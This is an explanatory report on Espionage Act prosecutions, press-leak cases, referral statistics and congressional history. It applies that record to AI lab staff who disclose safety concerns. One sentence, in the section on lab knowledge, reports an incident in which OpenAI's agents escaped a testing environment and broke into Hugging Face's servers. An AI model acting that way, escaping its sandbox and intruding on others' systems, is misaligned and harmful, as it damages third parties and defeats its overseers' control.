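# Why the US prosecutes foreign agents but rarely press leaks, and what this implies for AI lab staff who disclose safety concerns

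## The laws and duties that keep secrets, and the people who may receive them

The Espionage Act of 1917 is the main United States law against giving away military and intelligence secrets. Federal prosecutors have used it mostly in foreign-agent cases, in which someone passes secrets, or tries to pass them, to a foreign government or its agent. They have used it much less often for press leaks, in which an insider gives protected information to a journalist or publisher without permission. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a Congressional Research Service survey, describes the charges against people who went to news outlets as a recent development.

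Some staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want to make safety disclosures, which means telling outsiders about risks from those systems or about failings in a company's safety work. The government's record of punishing spies far more often than press sources may be a poor guide to what these people can expect. Prosecutors built that record with criminal statutes that guard the government's own secrets, while a lab employee mostly owes secrecy to an employer, under different rules. The record might still be useful if institutions in general go easier on a leaker with a public motive than on a traitor.

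### The Espionage Act

The Act now occupies sections 793 to 798 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes. The main provisions are sections 793, 794 and 798. They mostly protect "national defence information", a category that overlaps with classified information but is not identical to it.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793(a)–(c) | Gathering, copying or receiving national defence information | Intent or reason to believe that it "is to be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation | 10 years |
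| 793(d)–(e) | Passing it to someone "not entitled to receive it", or keeping it from the official who is | Wilfulness; for information as opposed to documents and objects, also reason to believe that it "could be used" in those ways | 10 years |
| 793(f) | Allowing its loss, theft or removal, or failing to report this | Gross negligence, or knowledge of the loss in the case of a failure to report | 10 years |
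| 794(a) | Delivering it to a foreign government, party or armed force, or to a citizen or agent of one | Intent or reason to believe that it "is to be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | "Knowingly and willfully" | 10 years |

Section 793, which the U.S. Code heads *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, covers conduct ranging from a spy sketching a dockyard to an official carelessly losing a file. It has no separate rule for the press, so a reporter is a person "not entitled to receive it", just as a neighbour or a business partner would be. The difference in wording between "is to be used" and "could be used" matters because an official who leaks to inform voters may not be thinking of any foreign nation using the information,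 yet still have reason to believe that one could. As Mulligan and Elsea point out, prosecutors need not prove even that when the leaker hands over a document instead of describing its contents.

Section 794 covers what lawyers call classic spying. A court may impose any prison term up to life, or a death sentence only if the offence exposed an American agent who then died, or directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans, communications intelligence or something of similar weight. A separate wartime clause covers anyone who collects or publishes military information intending it to reach the enemy. In a 1988 decision that Mulligan and Elsea quote, a federal appeals court called the identity of the recipient "the critical point to note" in distinguishing section 794 from section 793. The gap in penalties dates from the original 1917 Act, which set a peacetime maximum of two years for gathering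 defence information and twenty for delivering it to a foreign government.

Congress added section 798 of the U.S. Code in 1951. Unlike the neighbouring sections, it applies only to classified information, and it explicitly forbids publishing that information. Mulligan and Elsea read the section's phrase "prejudicial to the safety or interest of the United States" as a condition on every disclosure, though grammatically it could limit only the verb "uses". The section makes one exception relevant to whistleblowers, for giving the information to a congressional committee that has lawfully demanded it.

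No single US statute punishes every disclosure of classified information. Besides the Espionage Act, there are narrower laws, including laws against stealing government property, officials taking classified papers home, and naming covert agents. Which laws apply depends on the facts of the disclosure.

### How far "national defence" reaches

The Act does not define national defence. The leading interpretation comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet citizen and agent, paid Salich, a civilian investigator at the Naval Intelligence office in San Pedro, California, for the contents of more than fifty reports. The reports mostly tracked Japanese officials and private citizens on the west coast, with some material on fishing boats suspected of spying. A jury convicted both men, and Gorin was sentenced to six years in prison.

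The defendants argued that the Act protected only information about the places and things it listed, such as ships, forts and code books. On any wider reading, they said, a jury could decide that an innocuous report on a crop yield was "connected" with the national defence, and nobody could know in advance what was criminal. The justices disagreed and accepted the government's description of national defence as a "generic concept of broad connotations", covering the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". In their view, the required state of mind kept this broad law from being too vague. The defendant must have intended, or had reason to believe, that the information was to be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, which the Court took to require bad faith. A defendant could hardly have such intent when sharing material that Congress or the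 military had already published.

Other parts of the ruling favour prosecutors. Helping a foreign nation is enough by itself, even if that nation is friendly and the United States suffers no injury. The jury, not the judge, decides whether the information related to national defence, and the connection must be reasonable and direct.

Gorin was working for a foreign power, and it is doubtful how far the bad-faith requirement applies to someone who talks to a reporter. In the 2012 prosecution of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, the trial court's *Memorandum Opinion* tied that requirement to the provisions that refer to intent or reason to believe the information "is to be used". The provisions on passing information to unauthorised people have the looser "could be used". Mulligan and Elsea record that trial judges have disagreed on the point. One ruled in 2006, in a case against lobbyists,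 that the government had to prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. Later judges, including Kiriakou's, required no intent to do harm. The safeguard that the Supreme Court relied on in 1941 is therefore weakest in the provisions that a press source would face.

A different limit on the Espionage Act probably matters more for AI labs. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Heine* (1945), a naturalised American who had once managed Ford's business in Germany had compiled reports on US aircraft production for Volkswagen. His sources included magazines, technical catalogues, letters from manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. Judge Learned Hand accepted that a jury could find the reports were meant to inform the German state about American defences. But anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found the same facts,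 and no public authority had asked the manufacturers to withhold them. Hand reasoned that every activity contributes to a modern war, and he would not extend the Act to all of them.

Courts have since required that the information be "closely held", which has almost always meant classified government information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*. The article discusses the case of Dongfan Greg Chung, who was convicted of economic espionage over aerospace technology. In 2011 an appeals court upheld his sentence under the guideline for gathering national defence information, although the material was unclassified and came from a private company. John Cline, the lawyer who sought a rehearing, warned that the same logic could bring private, unclassified material under section 793, but the court refused the petition.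 The decision concerned a sentencing guideline, not the definition of the crime, so it is weak support for prosecuting someone who discloses a private lab's secrets, though it makes it harder to say that the Act could never apply.

Nuclear weapons information is an exception. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, explain that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats certain weapons information as classified from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside government. They argue that an AI model's output could qualify, even if the model assembled it from public sources. If they are right, a lab that tests whether its model can design a bomb might produce legally restricted data by recording the answer. According to Mulligan and Elsea, disclosing such data with reason to believe it could help a foreign nation carries up to ten years in prison, and disclosing it with intent to help one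 carries up to life.

### What lab staff know, and what binds them

Most of an AI lab's secrets are unrelated to nuclear weapons. Some staff have access to model weights, which researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, describe as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights effectively has the model. Staff also know training methods. A later RAND report uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Staff can remember much of this knowledge without taking any files from the building.

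Another kind of knowledge is evaluation results, the findings of tests on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Incident reports are another, such as the one a lab would write about the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. The last kind is knowledge of internal safety disputes, meaning who objected to what and how the managers replied. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes both the July episode and one such dispute.

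A safety disclosure will usually draw on evaluations, incidents and disputes, and seldom needs the weights or the training recipe. A lab may still call that material secret. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI listed "confidential performance metrics" and future research directions among the secrets it wanted protected, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*. On its face, the term "performance metrics" includes bad evaluation results.

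An employee's duty to keep this information secret comes from the employment contract, company policy and trade secret law. When Xuechen Li, an engineer, joined xAI, the agreement covered "trade secrets, proprietary technology, inventions, mask works, ideas, processes" and more, as quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. The word "ideas" alone covers most of a researcher's work. Beck Reed Riden note that xAI's agreements also forbid disclosure after the job ends. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" among its examples of misconduct that staff can report, along with violations of AI safety policy. An employee who tells a newspaper about a safety violation may therefore be committing misconduct on the same list. Trade secret law protects information that has economic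 value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

These duties differ from the Espionage Act in who enforces them. Under the Act, a federal prosecutor must decide to bring charges and then persuade a jury. An employer needs neither a prosecutor nor a jury to dismiss someone for breaking company policy, and it can sue over the contract on its own initiative. Trade secret theft can also be a federal crime, but the company will usually be the first to act on a safety disclosure. The government's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a company will respond.

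Lab staff have complained mostly about contracts. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former lab employees, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their protective measures. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies at fault. They accepted that trade secrets deserve protection and that, once there was an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, concerns should go through it first.

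### One evaluation result, five recipients

The recipient matters for lab secrets, as it does under the Espionage Act. Most disclosures go to a foreign state, a competitor, the press or public, a government body, or an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a lab lets examine its models or incidents, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose a researcher has an unreleased evaluation showing that a model gave novices useful help in attacking the software that runs a power grid, and that the safeguards failed to stop it. The researcher sends the same file to each recipient in turn, without the company's permission.

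If a lab's test report goes to a foreign state, the obvious law is the Economic Espionage Act, which is separate from the Espionage Act and covers trade secrets. Its gravest offence is stealing them for a foreign government's benefit. *AI Trade Secret Conviction Highlights Espionage Risks* (Toren, 2026) reports that on January 30, 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for China's benefit. He was found guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Section 794 of the Espionage Act would apply only if the test result counted as national defence information, which is more likely if the lab ran the test for a government agency. Export controls, the rules on what technology may go abroad, might also apply. On June 12, 2026 the government imposed them on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos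 5, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first time they have restricted foreign access to frontier models. It is less clear whether controls on a model also cover a test report about it.

When a competitor receives the file, contract and trade secret law apply. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li is typical. It alleges breach of the confidentiality agreement and misappropriation of trade secrets, and adds computer access and fraud claims.

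Sending the file to a newspaper or posting it online is subject to the same contract and trade secret statutes, and to company policy. Section 793 would apply only if the file contained national defence information, and the newspaper would then be another person not entitled to receive it. If the test had been about designing a nuclear weapon, the Atomic Energy Act might also apply.

Whistleblower law becomes relevant when staff disclose information to a government body. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the basic idea that an employer should not be free to retaliate against staff who report important information about its wrongdoing through the proper channels. Retaliation means dismissal, loss of pay or another penalty for the disclosure. OpenAI says its staff have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the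 California Attorney General. William Saunders (2024) took concerns about OpenAI to a Senate committee after resigning from the company. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told senators that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments. Her advice was about what companies should share, and it gives individual employees no legal protection.

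Disclosure to an outside evaluator is the least settled case. The relevant law is mainly contract law, applied to the lab's agreement with the evaluator and to the employee's own agreement and its accompanying policies. Sending a file could be a breach for one team even if another team may send it freely. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to ABC News, OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns.

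## The record of prosecutions, from 1917 to 2026

In 1985 the FBI arrested several spies, including John Walker, Ronald Pelton, Jonathan Pollard and Larry Wu-tai Chin, who had spied for the Soviet Union, Israel and China. There were more foreign-agent cases that year than press-leak prosecutions from 1917 through 2008. The usual count for that period is three press-leak prosecutions, against Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo in 1971, Samuel Morison in 1984 and Lawrence Franklin in 2005. By 2013 there had been eight more, all under President Obama, according to *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of how the government enforces its leak laws.

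### Counting the cases

Press cases are easier to count because press-freedom groups keep lists of them. *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (Rottman, Noble and colleagues, 2019), produced for the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, lists 65 cases from 1778 to May 2019. The list includes any formal effort to investigate a leak, prosecute someone for it or force a reporter to talk about it. In one case, the Senate confined the reporter John Nugent for a month in 1848 but never learned who had given him a secret treaty.

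The middle column below sorts those 65 entries by date. The right-hand column covers a much narrower set of cases, starting with the eleven prosecutions that Pozen gives as the standard list and adding later ones on the same basis.

| Period | Entries in the Reporters Committee list | Prosecutions over press leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1778–1916 | 8 | 0 |
| 1917–1968 | 7 | 0 |
| Nixon, 1969–1974 | 7 | 1 |
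| Ford to Clinton, 1974–2000 | 8 | 1 |
| George W. Bush, 2001–2008 | 11 | 1 |
| Obama, 2009–2016 | 14 | 8 |
| Trump, 2017–2020 | 10 (to May 2019) | 6 |
| Biden, 2021–2024 | outside the list | 0 |
| Trump, from January 2025 | outside the list | at least 4 |

The six in Trump's first term are Reality Winner, Terry Albury, Joshua Schulte, Daniel Hale, Henry Frese and Julian Assange. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which keeps its own list of press-related Espionage Act cases, also finds that the Obama and Trump administrations charged more press sources than all earlier administrations combined. The institute last updated its list in September 2024, before the newest cases.

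Neither group counts foreign-agent cases, so the ratio of foreign-agent to leak cases cannot be calculated for each administration, and the comparison relies on looser evidence. Pozen and Just Security, a law and policy site, both support the view that most Espionage Act prosecutions have been foreign-agent cases, and Just Security extends this to both world wars. That description needs correcting for the First World War, when prosecutors used a different part of the 1917 Act, on obstructing the draft, against roughly two thousand people, many of them for speeches and pamphlets. Those cases did not involve secrets, so they count as neither foreign-agent nor leak cases, but they can inflate any total that includes every prosecution under the Act.

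Counts of press-leak prosecutions vary because people disagree about what qualifies as a press leak. Pozen thought the true figure in 2013 might be double the standard eleven. The standard list omits the 1957 court-martial of Colonel John Nickerson, who gave missile information to a columnist, but includes Chelsea Manning's. It also omits six people connected with the magazine *Amerasia*, whom the government pursued in 1945 and 1946, and Jonathan Randel, who leaked unclassified drug-enforcement information to a London newspaper, presumably because prosecutors charged him under other statutes. The list includes Franklin, although he talked to lobbyists and a diplomat, but not the two lobbyists.

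Websites have made it harder to decide what counts as a press leak. The table includes disclosures to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, but excludes the case of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman whom prosecutors charged in 2023 with posting classified documents in an online chat group. Reversing both choices would change the totals for three administrations, but the count would still jump after 2009.

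### From referral to charge

An agency that suspects a leak of its secrets can send the Justice Department a "crimes report", and the department then decides whether to investigate. The best figures on what happens next cover 2005 to 2009 and come from answers the FBI gave Congress. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, publicised those answers in *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010), which gives the first three numbers below. The last is from Dark Reading's *FBI Finds Suspects In Half Of Leak Cases*.

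| Step, 2005–2009 | Number | Share of the step before | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks referred | 183 | | |
| Investigations opened | 26 | 14% | 14% |
| Suspects identified | 14 | 54% | 8% |
| Suspects prosecuted by April 2010 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

These rates are approximate. The FBI opened some investigations on its own initiative, so the 26 may not all have started with a referral, and one investigation can involve more than one suspect.

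The figure of zero was soon out of date. The FBI's answers reached Congress on April 8, 2010, and six days later a grand jury indicted Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA). Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, was indicted that December. Both investigations had begun under President Bush. If both men were among the 14 suspects, prosecutors eventually charged one suspect in seven, and about 1% of the leaks referred led to charges.

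Most leak cases ended before an investigation began. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Justice Department told Congress the usual referral lacked the information needed to open one, most often a full list of the people with authorised access to the leaked material. The department added that prosecution was "extremely rare" even when investigators had a suspect.

Figures for earlier and longer periods are similar. In February 2008 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that none of the leak cases the committee had asked about had reached prosecution and that 21 were still open, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q* (2009), citing the same answers, put the total at more than 100 investigations since 2001. Pozen notes that there were some 1,500 referrals and 200 investigations, or 13%, over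 about three decades to 2011. He put the historical indictment rate below 0.3% of the leaks that intelligence agencies had referred or that officials had otherwise documented in public.

Referrals later rose steeply without a matching rise in charges. Agencies made between 18 and 55 referrals a year from 2009 to 2015, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained. The Federation's *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) gives 37 for 2016, which brings the total under Obama to 315, or about 39 a year. Government Executive's *Agencies Under Trump Are Reporting More Leaks of Classified Information* (2019) gives 120 for 2017 and 88 for 2018. The Intercept (2021) gives 71 for 2019, and a Department of Justice letter gives 55 for 2020. The total for Trump's first term is 334, or about 84 a year.

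The first table lists eight prosecutions under Obama, against 315 referrals (2.5%), and six in Trump's first term, against 334 referrals (1.8%). The two rates are too close, and the numbers too small, to show that either administration was harsher per referral. Charges also lag behind leaks by years. Obama's total includes cases that started under Bush, and Assange's 2019 indictment concerned material that WikiLeaks had received in 2010.

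The biggest omission from all these figures is leaks that no agency reports. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. In a Harvard survey from the same decade, 42% of the current and former senior officials who replied admitted leaking to the press, though not necessarily classified information. Pozen cites both figures. If newspapers in 2005 to 2009 were still printing classified information at the 1986 rate, agencies were referring about one disclosure in eight, and the share that ended in a prosecution was nearer to one in a thousand than one in a hundred. This estimate combines data from the 1980s and the 2000s, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

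Even the number of referrals is uncertain for some years. In 2000, the attorney general estimated about 50 a year, but according to a CIA inspector general's report from that year, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, the CIA alone made about 200 crimes reports a year. The larger figure may include crimes other than leaks.

The figures also leave out punishment outside the courts. An agency can dismiss a leaker, suspend their pay or withdraw their access to secrets, and the public may never hear of it. The limited evidence suggests that agencies seldom punished leakers in these ways. Pozen cites a government audit of 68 Defense Department leak investigations between 1975 and 1982, in which auditors found no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust.

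### The main press cases and their sentences

Most of the details below come from Mulligan and Elsea. The years in the first column are those of the first charges.

| Defendant | Disclosed to | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg and Russo (1971) | Newspapers | Espionage Act, conversion of government property, conspiracy | Mistrial; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Franklin (2005) | Two lobbyists and an Israeli diplomat | Espionage Act, conspiracy | Guilty plea; about 12 years, later 10 months' community confinement |
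| Rosen and Weissman (2005) | Journalists and others | Conspiracy to pass on defence information | Prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Drake (2010) | *Baltimore Sun* | Ten felonies, five under the Espionage Act | Guilty plea to a misdemeanour; one year's probation |
| Manning (2010) | WikiLeaks | Espionage Act, aiding the enemy and others, at court-martial | Acquittal on aiding the enemy; 35 years, which Obama commuted in 2017 |
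| Sterling (2010) | A *New York Times* reporter | Espionage Act and others | Jury conviction; 42 months |
| Kiriakou (2012) | Journalists | Espionage Act, naming a covert officer, false statements | Guilty plea to naming the officer; 30 months |
| Snowden (2013) | *Guardian* and *Washington Post* | Sections 793 and 798, theft | No trial; he is in Russia |
| Winner (2017) | The Intercept | Section 793 | Guilty plea; 63 months |
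| Hale (2019) | A reporter | Sections 793 and 798 | Guilty plea; 45 months |
| Assange (2019) | The public, as publisher of WikiLeaks | Computer intrusion, then 17 Espionage Act counts | Guilty plea to one count in 2024; time already served |

Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. He and his colleague Russo had been on trial for more than two months when evidence of government misconduct ended the case without a verdict on whether the disclosure was a crime. Officials had ordered a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and the government had failed to disclose wiretaps and had destroyed evidence.

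Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, thought officials were paying too little attention to the threat from Iran. He shared his concerns and classified information about American forces in Iraq with an Israeli diplomat and with Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman of the lobbying group AIPAC. One of the two counts he admitted was conspiring to pass classified information to a foreign government's agent, so his case was part leak case and part foreign-agent case. Prosecutors then charged the lobbyists, who had never held government jobs with access to secrets, but later dropped the case. Franklin's sentence fell from about 12 years in prison to 10 months of community confinement, according to a *New York Times* list reposted in *Nine Leak-Related Cases* (cleowaller, 2013).

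The case against Drake collapsed almost as completely. He had spoken to a newspaper about what he saw as mismanagement at the NSA. Much of the material turned out to be unclassified or already discussed in public by other officials. The judge reportedly called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable" and refused to add a fine to the probation and 240 hours of community service.

Manning, an army intelligence analyst, sent WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables and video of an airstrike that killed civilians. Prosecutors charged Manning with aiding the enemy, which carried a possible sentence of death or life in prison. A conviction on that charge would have equated leaking for publication with helping a hostile army. The military court acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy but imposed a 35-year sentence for other offenses.

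Sterling went to trial after telling the reporter James Risen about a CIA operation to feed Iran flawed nuclear designs. He had first taken his concerns about the operation to the Senate Intelligence Committee. John Kiriakou, also a former CIA officer, avoided an Espionage Act conviction by admitting that he had given a reporter a covert officer's name. Edward Snowden, a contractor who exposed the NSA's collection of data, fled before the government could arrest him, and the charges against him remain open.

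Winner, also an NSA contractor, got more than five years in prison for leaking one report about Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. Hale, a former intelligence analyst, faced charges under both sections 793 and 798, according to the indictment in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Press-related prosecutions under the Espionage Act*.

Assange is the only defendant in the table who published the secrets himself. The Obama administration explored a case against him and dropped it, and the Trump administration later revived it, according to *US Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media*, which the Assange Campaign reposted from the Reporters Committee. Prosecutors first charged him with conspiracy to break into a computer and added Espionage Act counts a few weeks later. His guilty plea in 2024 left open whether the First Amendment protects a publisher.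 Mulligan and Elsea report that, as of 2023, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for receiving or publishing secrets. They add that no leaker had ever been acquitted on the grounds that the public interest in the information outweighed an unlawful disclosure.

Apart from Manning, the press sources in the table who went to prison got 30 to 63 months. Others got less. Stephen Kim, a State Department analyst who told Fox News about North Korea's nuclear plans, got 13 months, and Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator who leaked to a blogger, got 20. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave classified material to his biographer, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $100,000 fine.

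Courts have punished foreign agents far more heavily than press leakers. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI received life sentences for spying for Moscow, and so did Pollard, who had spied for an ally. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst working for Cuba, got 25 years. The shorter sentences are closer to those in press cases. Korbein Schultz, an army analyst who sold documents to a contact in China, received a seven-year sentence in 2025, less than two years longer than Winner's.

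Some leakers who were not working for a foreign government have received sentences as long as a spy's. Schulte, a CIA engineer who sent WikiLeaks the agency's hacking tools, got 40 years in 2024 for that and other crimes, including possession of child abuse images. Teixeira got 15 years the same year. Like Manning, both had released large amounts of material, while Winner had released a single document. Sentences therefore seem to depend on how much was leaked as well as who received it, but the pattern is only suggestive because there are so few cases and Schulte was also sentenced for other crimes.

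### Rules, searches and new cases since January 2025

The Justice Department has long limited its own power to seek reporters' records. Under guidelines it first issued in 1970, prosecutors could subpoena a journalist only as a last resort and with the attorney general's approval. Pozen observes that this made it much harder to identify sources. When a special prosecutor with wider authority investigated the leak of a CIA officer's identity in the 2000s, Judith Miller of the *New York Times* spent 85 days in jail during a dispute over her testimony. The Biden administration tightened the limits so that prosecutors could rarely seek reporters' records.

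Those Biden-era protections ended in April 2025, according to Radio Free (2026). A year later Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said he would not hesitate to subpoena journalists to find the sources of classified leaks.

By July 2026 the second Trump administration had issued 15 subpoenas, warrants and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets in 18 months, nearly all in leak investigations, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026). The first Trump administration issued nine subpoenas in four years. The Biden administration issued 13, only one of them in a leak investigation, which it had inherited.

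The most intrusive order came in January 2026, when FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, a smartwatch and two laptops. They were gathering evidence against a contractor, Aurelio Perez-Lugones. *Putting Press Freedom to the Test* (Manes, Roberts and Schumer, 2026) says the search raised questions about how far the law protects journalists in leak cases.

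Most of the subpoenas failed. In March prosecutors sent three to *Wall Street Journal* reporters and one to a *Post* reporter over coverage of the Iran war, and in July they sent seven to the *New York Times* and its reporters over stories about the security of a plane Qatar had given Trump. They withdrew all eleven under pressure from judges. The law did not clearly require them to, and they might have won if they had persisted, at least on appeal. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court held that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse a grand jury's questions about their sources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), no federal appeals court appears to recognise such a right before a grand jury unless the subpoena was issued in bad faith.

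At least four press-leak prosecutions have begun since January 2025, all of them in 2026. The first was against Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator with a Pentagon contract. A Maryland grand jury indicted him on January 22 for keeping classified defence information and passing it to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). The Tracker labels the case as outside the Espionage Act, although the indictment describes conduct that section 793 covers, so a count that relied on that label would miss it.

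In April prosecutors charged Courtney Williams, who had worked for the army's Delta Force, with giving classified information to a journalist (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details*, 2026). The journalist, Seth Harp, named her as a source in a book and a magazine article. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes her as a whistleblower on sexual harassment and discrimination, and its advocacy chief, Seth Stern, objected to the prosecution. Both accounts can be true, because the same interviews can expose misconduct and contain classified details.

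Prosecutors charged James Comey, the former FBI director, on October 5, 2026, ten years to the day after the alleged leak. The two Espionage Act counts concern defence information that reached a *New York Times* reporter. Prosecutors filed the charges without a grand jury, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). Comey's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the case. They say that someone else passed the information on, and that investigations in 2017 and 2019 both found that no charges were warranted. The case is weak evidence about how prosecutors will treat an ordinary source, because Trump has been hostile to Comey for years and this is the administration's third attempt to prosecute him, according to Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak*.

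Ian Brinksman looks more like one. He was a software developer for a CIA contractor, and the FBI arrested him on October 23. Prosecutors say he opened five classified reports unrelated to his work and gave information from them to a journalist he was in a relationship with. She published at least five articles with matching material on Substack. The FBI's affidavit cites phone records, database logs and building entry records. No more than six people had visited her page from the government building, and investigators identified Brinksman as the only one who had opened all five reports and all five articles, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Fifteen years earlier, most referrals had stalled because nobody could list the people with access, but in this case investigators could get that list from the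 logs.

In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said there was "absolutely zero tolerance for leaking." Judge Anthony Trenga nevertheless refused to keep Brinksman, a CIA contractor charged under the Espionage Act, in jail before trial. In *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*, Gosztola (2026) calls that decision rare.

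Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, offered classified information to a friendly foreign government, partly, he wrote, because he disagreed with the administration's values. The man he dealt with was an undercover FBI agent, and Laatsch pleaded guilty in August 2026. No foreign government is known to have received the material he left for collection, whereas Brinksman's alleged disclosures reached anyone who read the newsletter. Laatsch's crime still carries the heavier maximum sentence, which is life in prison, compared with ten years for the count Brinksman faces.

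### How rare prosecution is now

Press-leak prosecutions have become less rare in absolute numbers. The government brought three in the 92 years to the end of 2008 and at least 18 in the 18 years since. The four in 2026 match the total for 2010, when the defendants were Drake, Manning, Kim and Sterling. All four of the new cases came within ten months, so a year with more than four is plausible.

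Prosecutions are still rare as a share of leaks. If agencies referred leaks in 2025 and 2026 at the average rate of Trump's first term, they made about 160 referrals, and four prosecutions would be 2.5% of them, the same share as under Obama. If newspapers and websites published classified information only as often as eight newspapers did in 1986, four prosecutions would be less than 1% of published leaks. Four prosecutions would make up a tenth of referrals only if referrals had fallen to about 20 a year, close to the lowest figure since 2009.

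These percentages describe the average leak, and investigators never identify the source of most leaks. A source whom the FBI has already identified is certainly more likely to be charged. In the one period with full figures, perhaps one suspect in seven faced charges, but the FBI identified those suspects before 2010, under administrations that had brought very few such cases.

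## Congress's refusals to make disclosure in general a crime

Members of Congress have considered a general ban on disclosing defence or classified information at least eight times since 1917, and no such ban is in force. Some proposals died in committee, others passed the House or the Senate, and in 2000 one passed both chambers but the president vetoed it. People who defend press sources often cite this history as proof that Congress never meant the Espionage Act to reach those sources, but it is less consistent than they suggest.

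### The press clause of 1917

The Wilson administration's first espionage bill reached Congress in February 1917, two days after the president announced the break in relations with Germany. One clause would have let him regulate military information in wartime, including troop movements, war plans, fortifications and anything else about the public defence that might be useful to the enemy. Anyone who collected, published or communicated information in breach of those regulations could have gone to prison for three years. *The Espionage Statutes and Publication of Defense Information* (Edgar and Schmidt, 1973), a study by two Columbia law professors, follows the clause through both chambers.

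The Senate passed the bill by 60 votes to 10, but the session ended before the House could act. The administration tried again in the next Congress, with a maximum sentence of ten years, while newspapers campaigned against the clause. Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa had already called it "an absolute overthrow of a free press", mainly because it required no intent to help the enemy. Thomas Walsh of Montana, its chief defender, admitted that innocent people might be punished but thought the war justified the risk. He pointed to a New York paper that had described a net across the harbour to stop submarines, and asked whether such a story should be legal. Hiram Johnson of California answered that it would be "infinitely better" to allow the story than to gag the press. The next morning the Senate struck out the clause by 39 votes to 38.

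The House struck out its own version of the provision by 221 to 167, then immediately adopted a substitute by 191 to 185. Under the substitute, a jury would have decided whether the published information was useful to the enemy. Negotiators from the two chambers wrote another version, which House Republicans agreed as a party to oppose. Wilson wrote to the House that some power of censorship was "absolutely necessary to the public safety", but the House voted 184 to 144 to remove the provision.

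Some opponents feared that officials would censor stories before publication, some did not want a wartime president to define the crime, and others wanted the law to require proof of a guilty purpose. Edgar and Schmidt think the missing intent requirement mattered most. The exchange between Walsh and Johnson supports their view, but a vote won by a majority of one cannot safely be attributed to a single reason. Party loyalty clearly played a part in the House as well.

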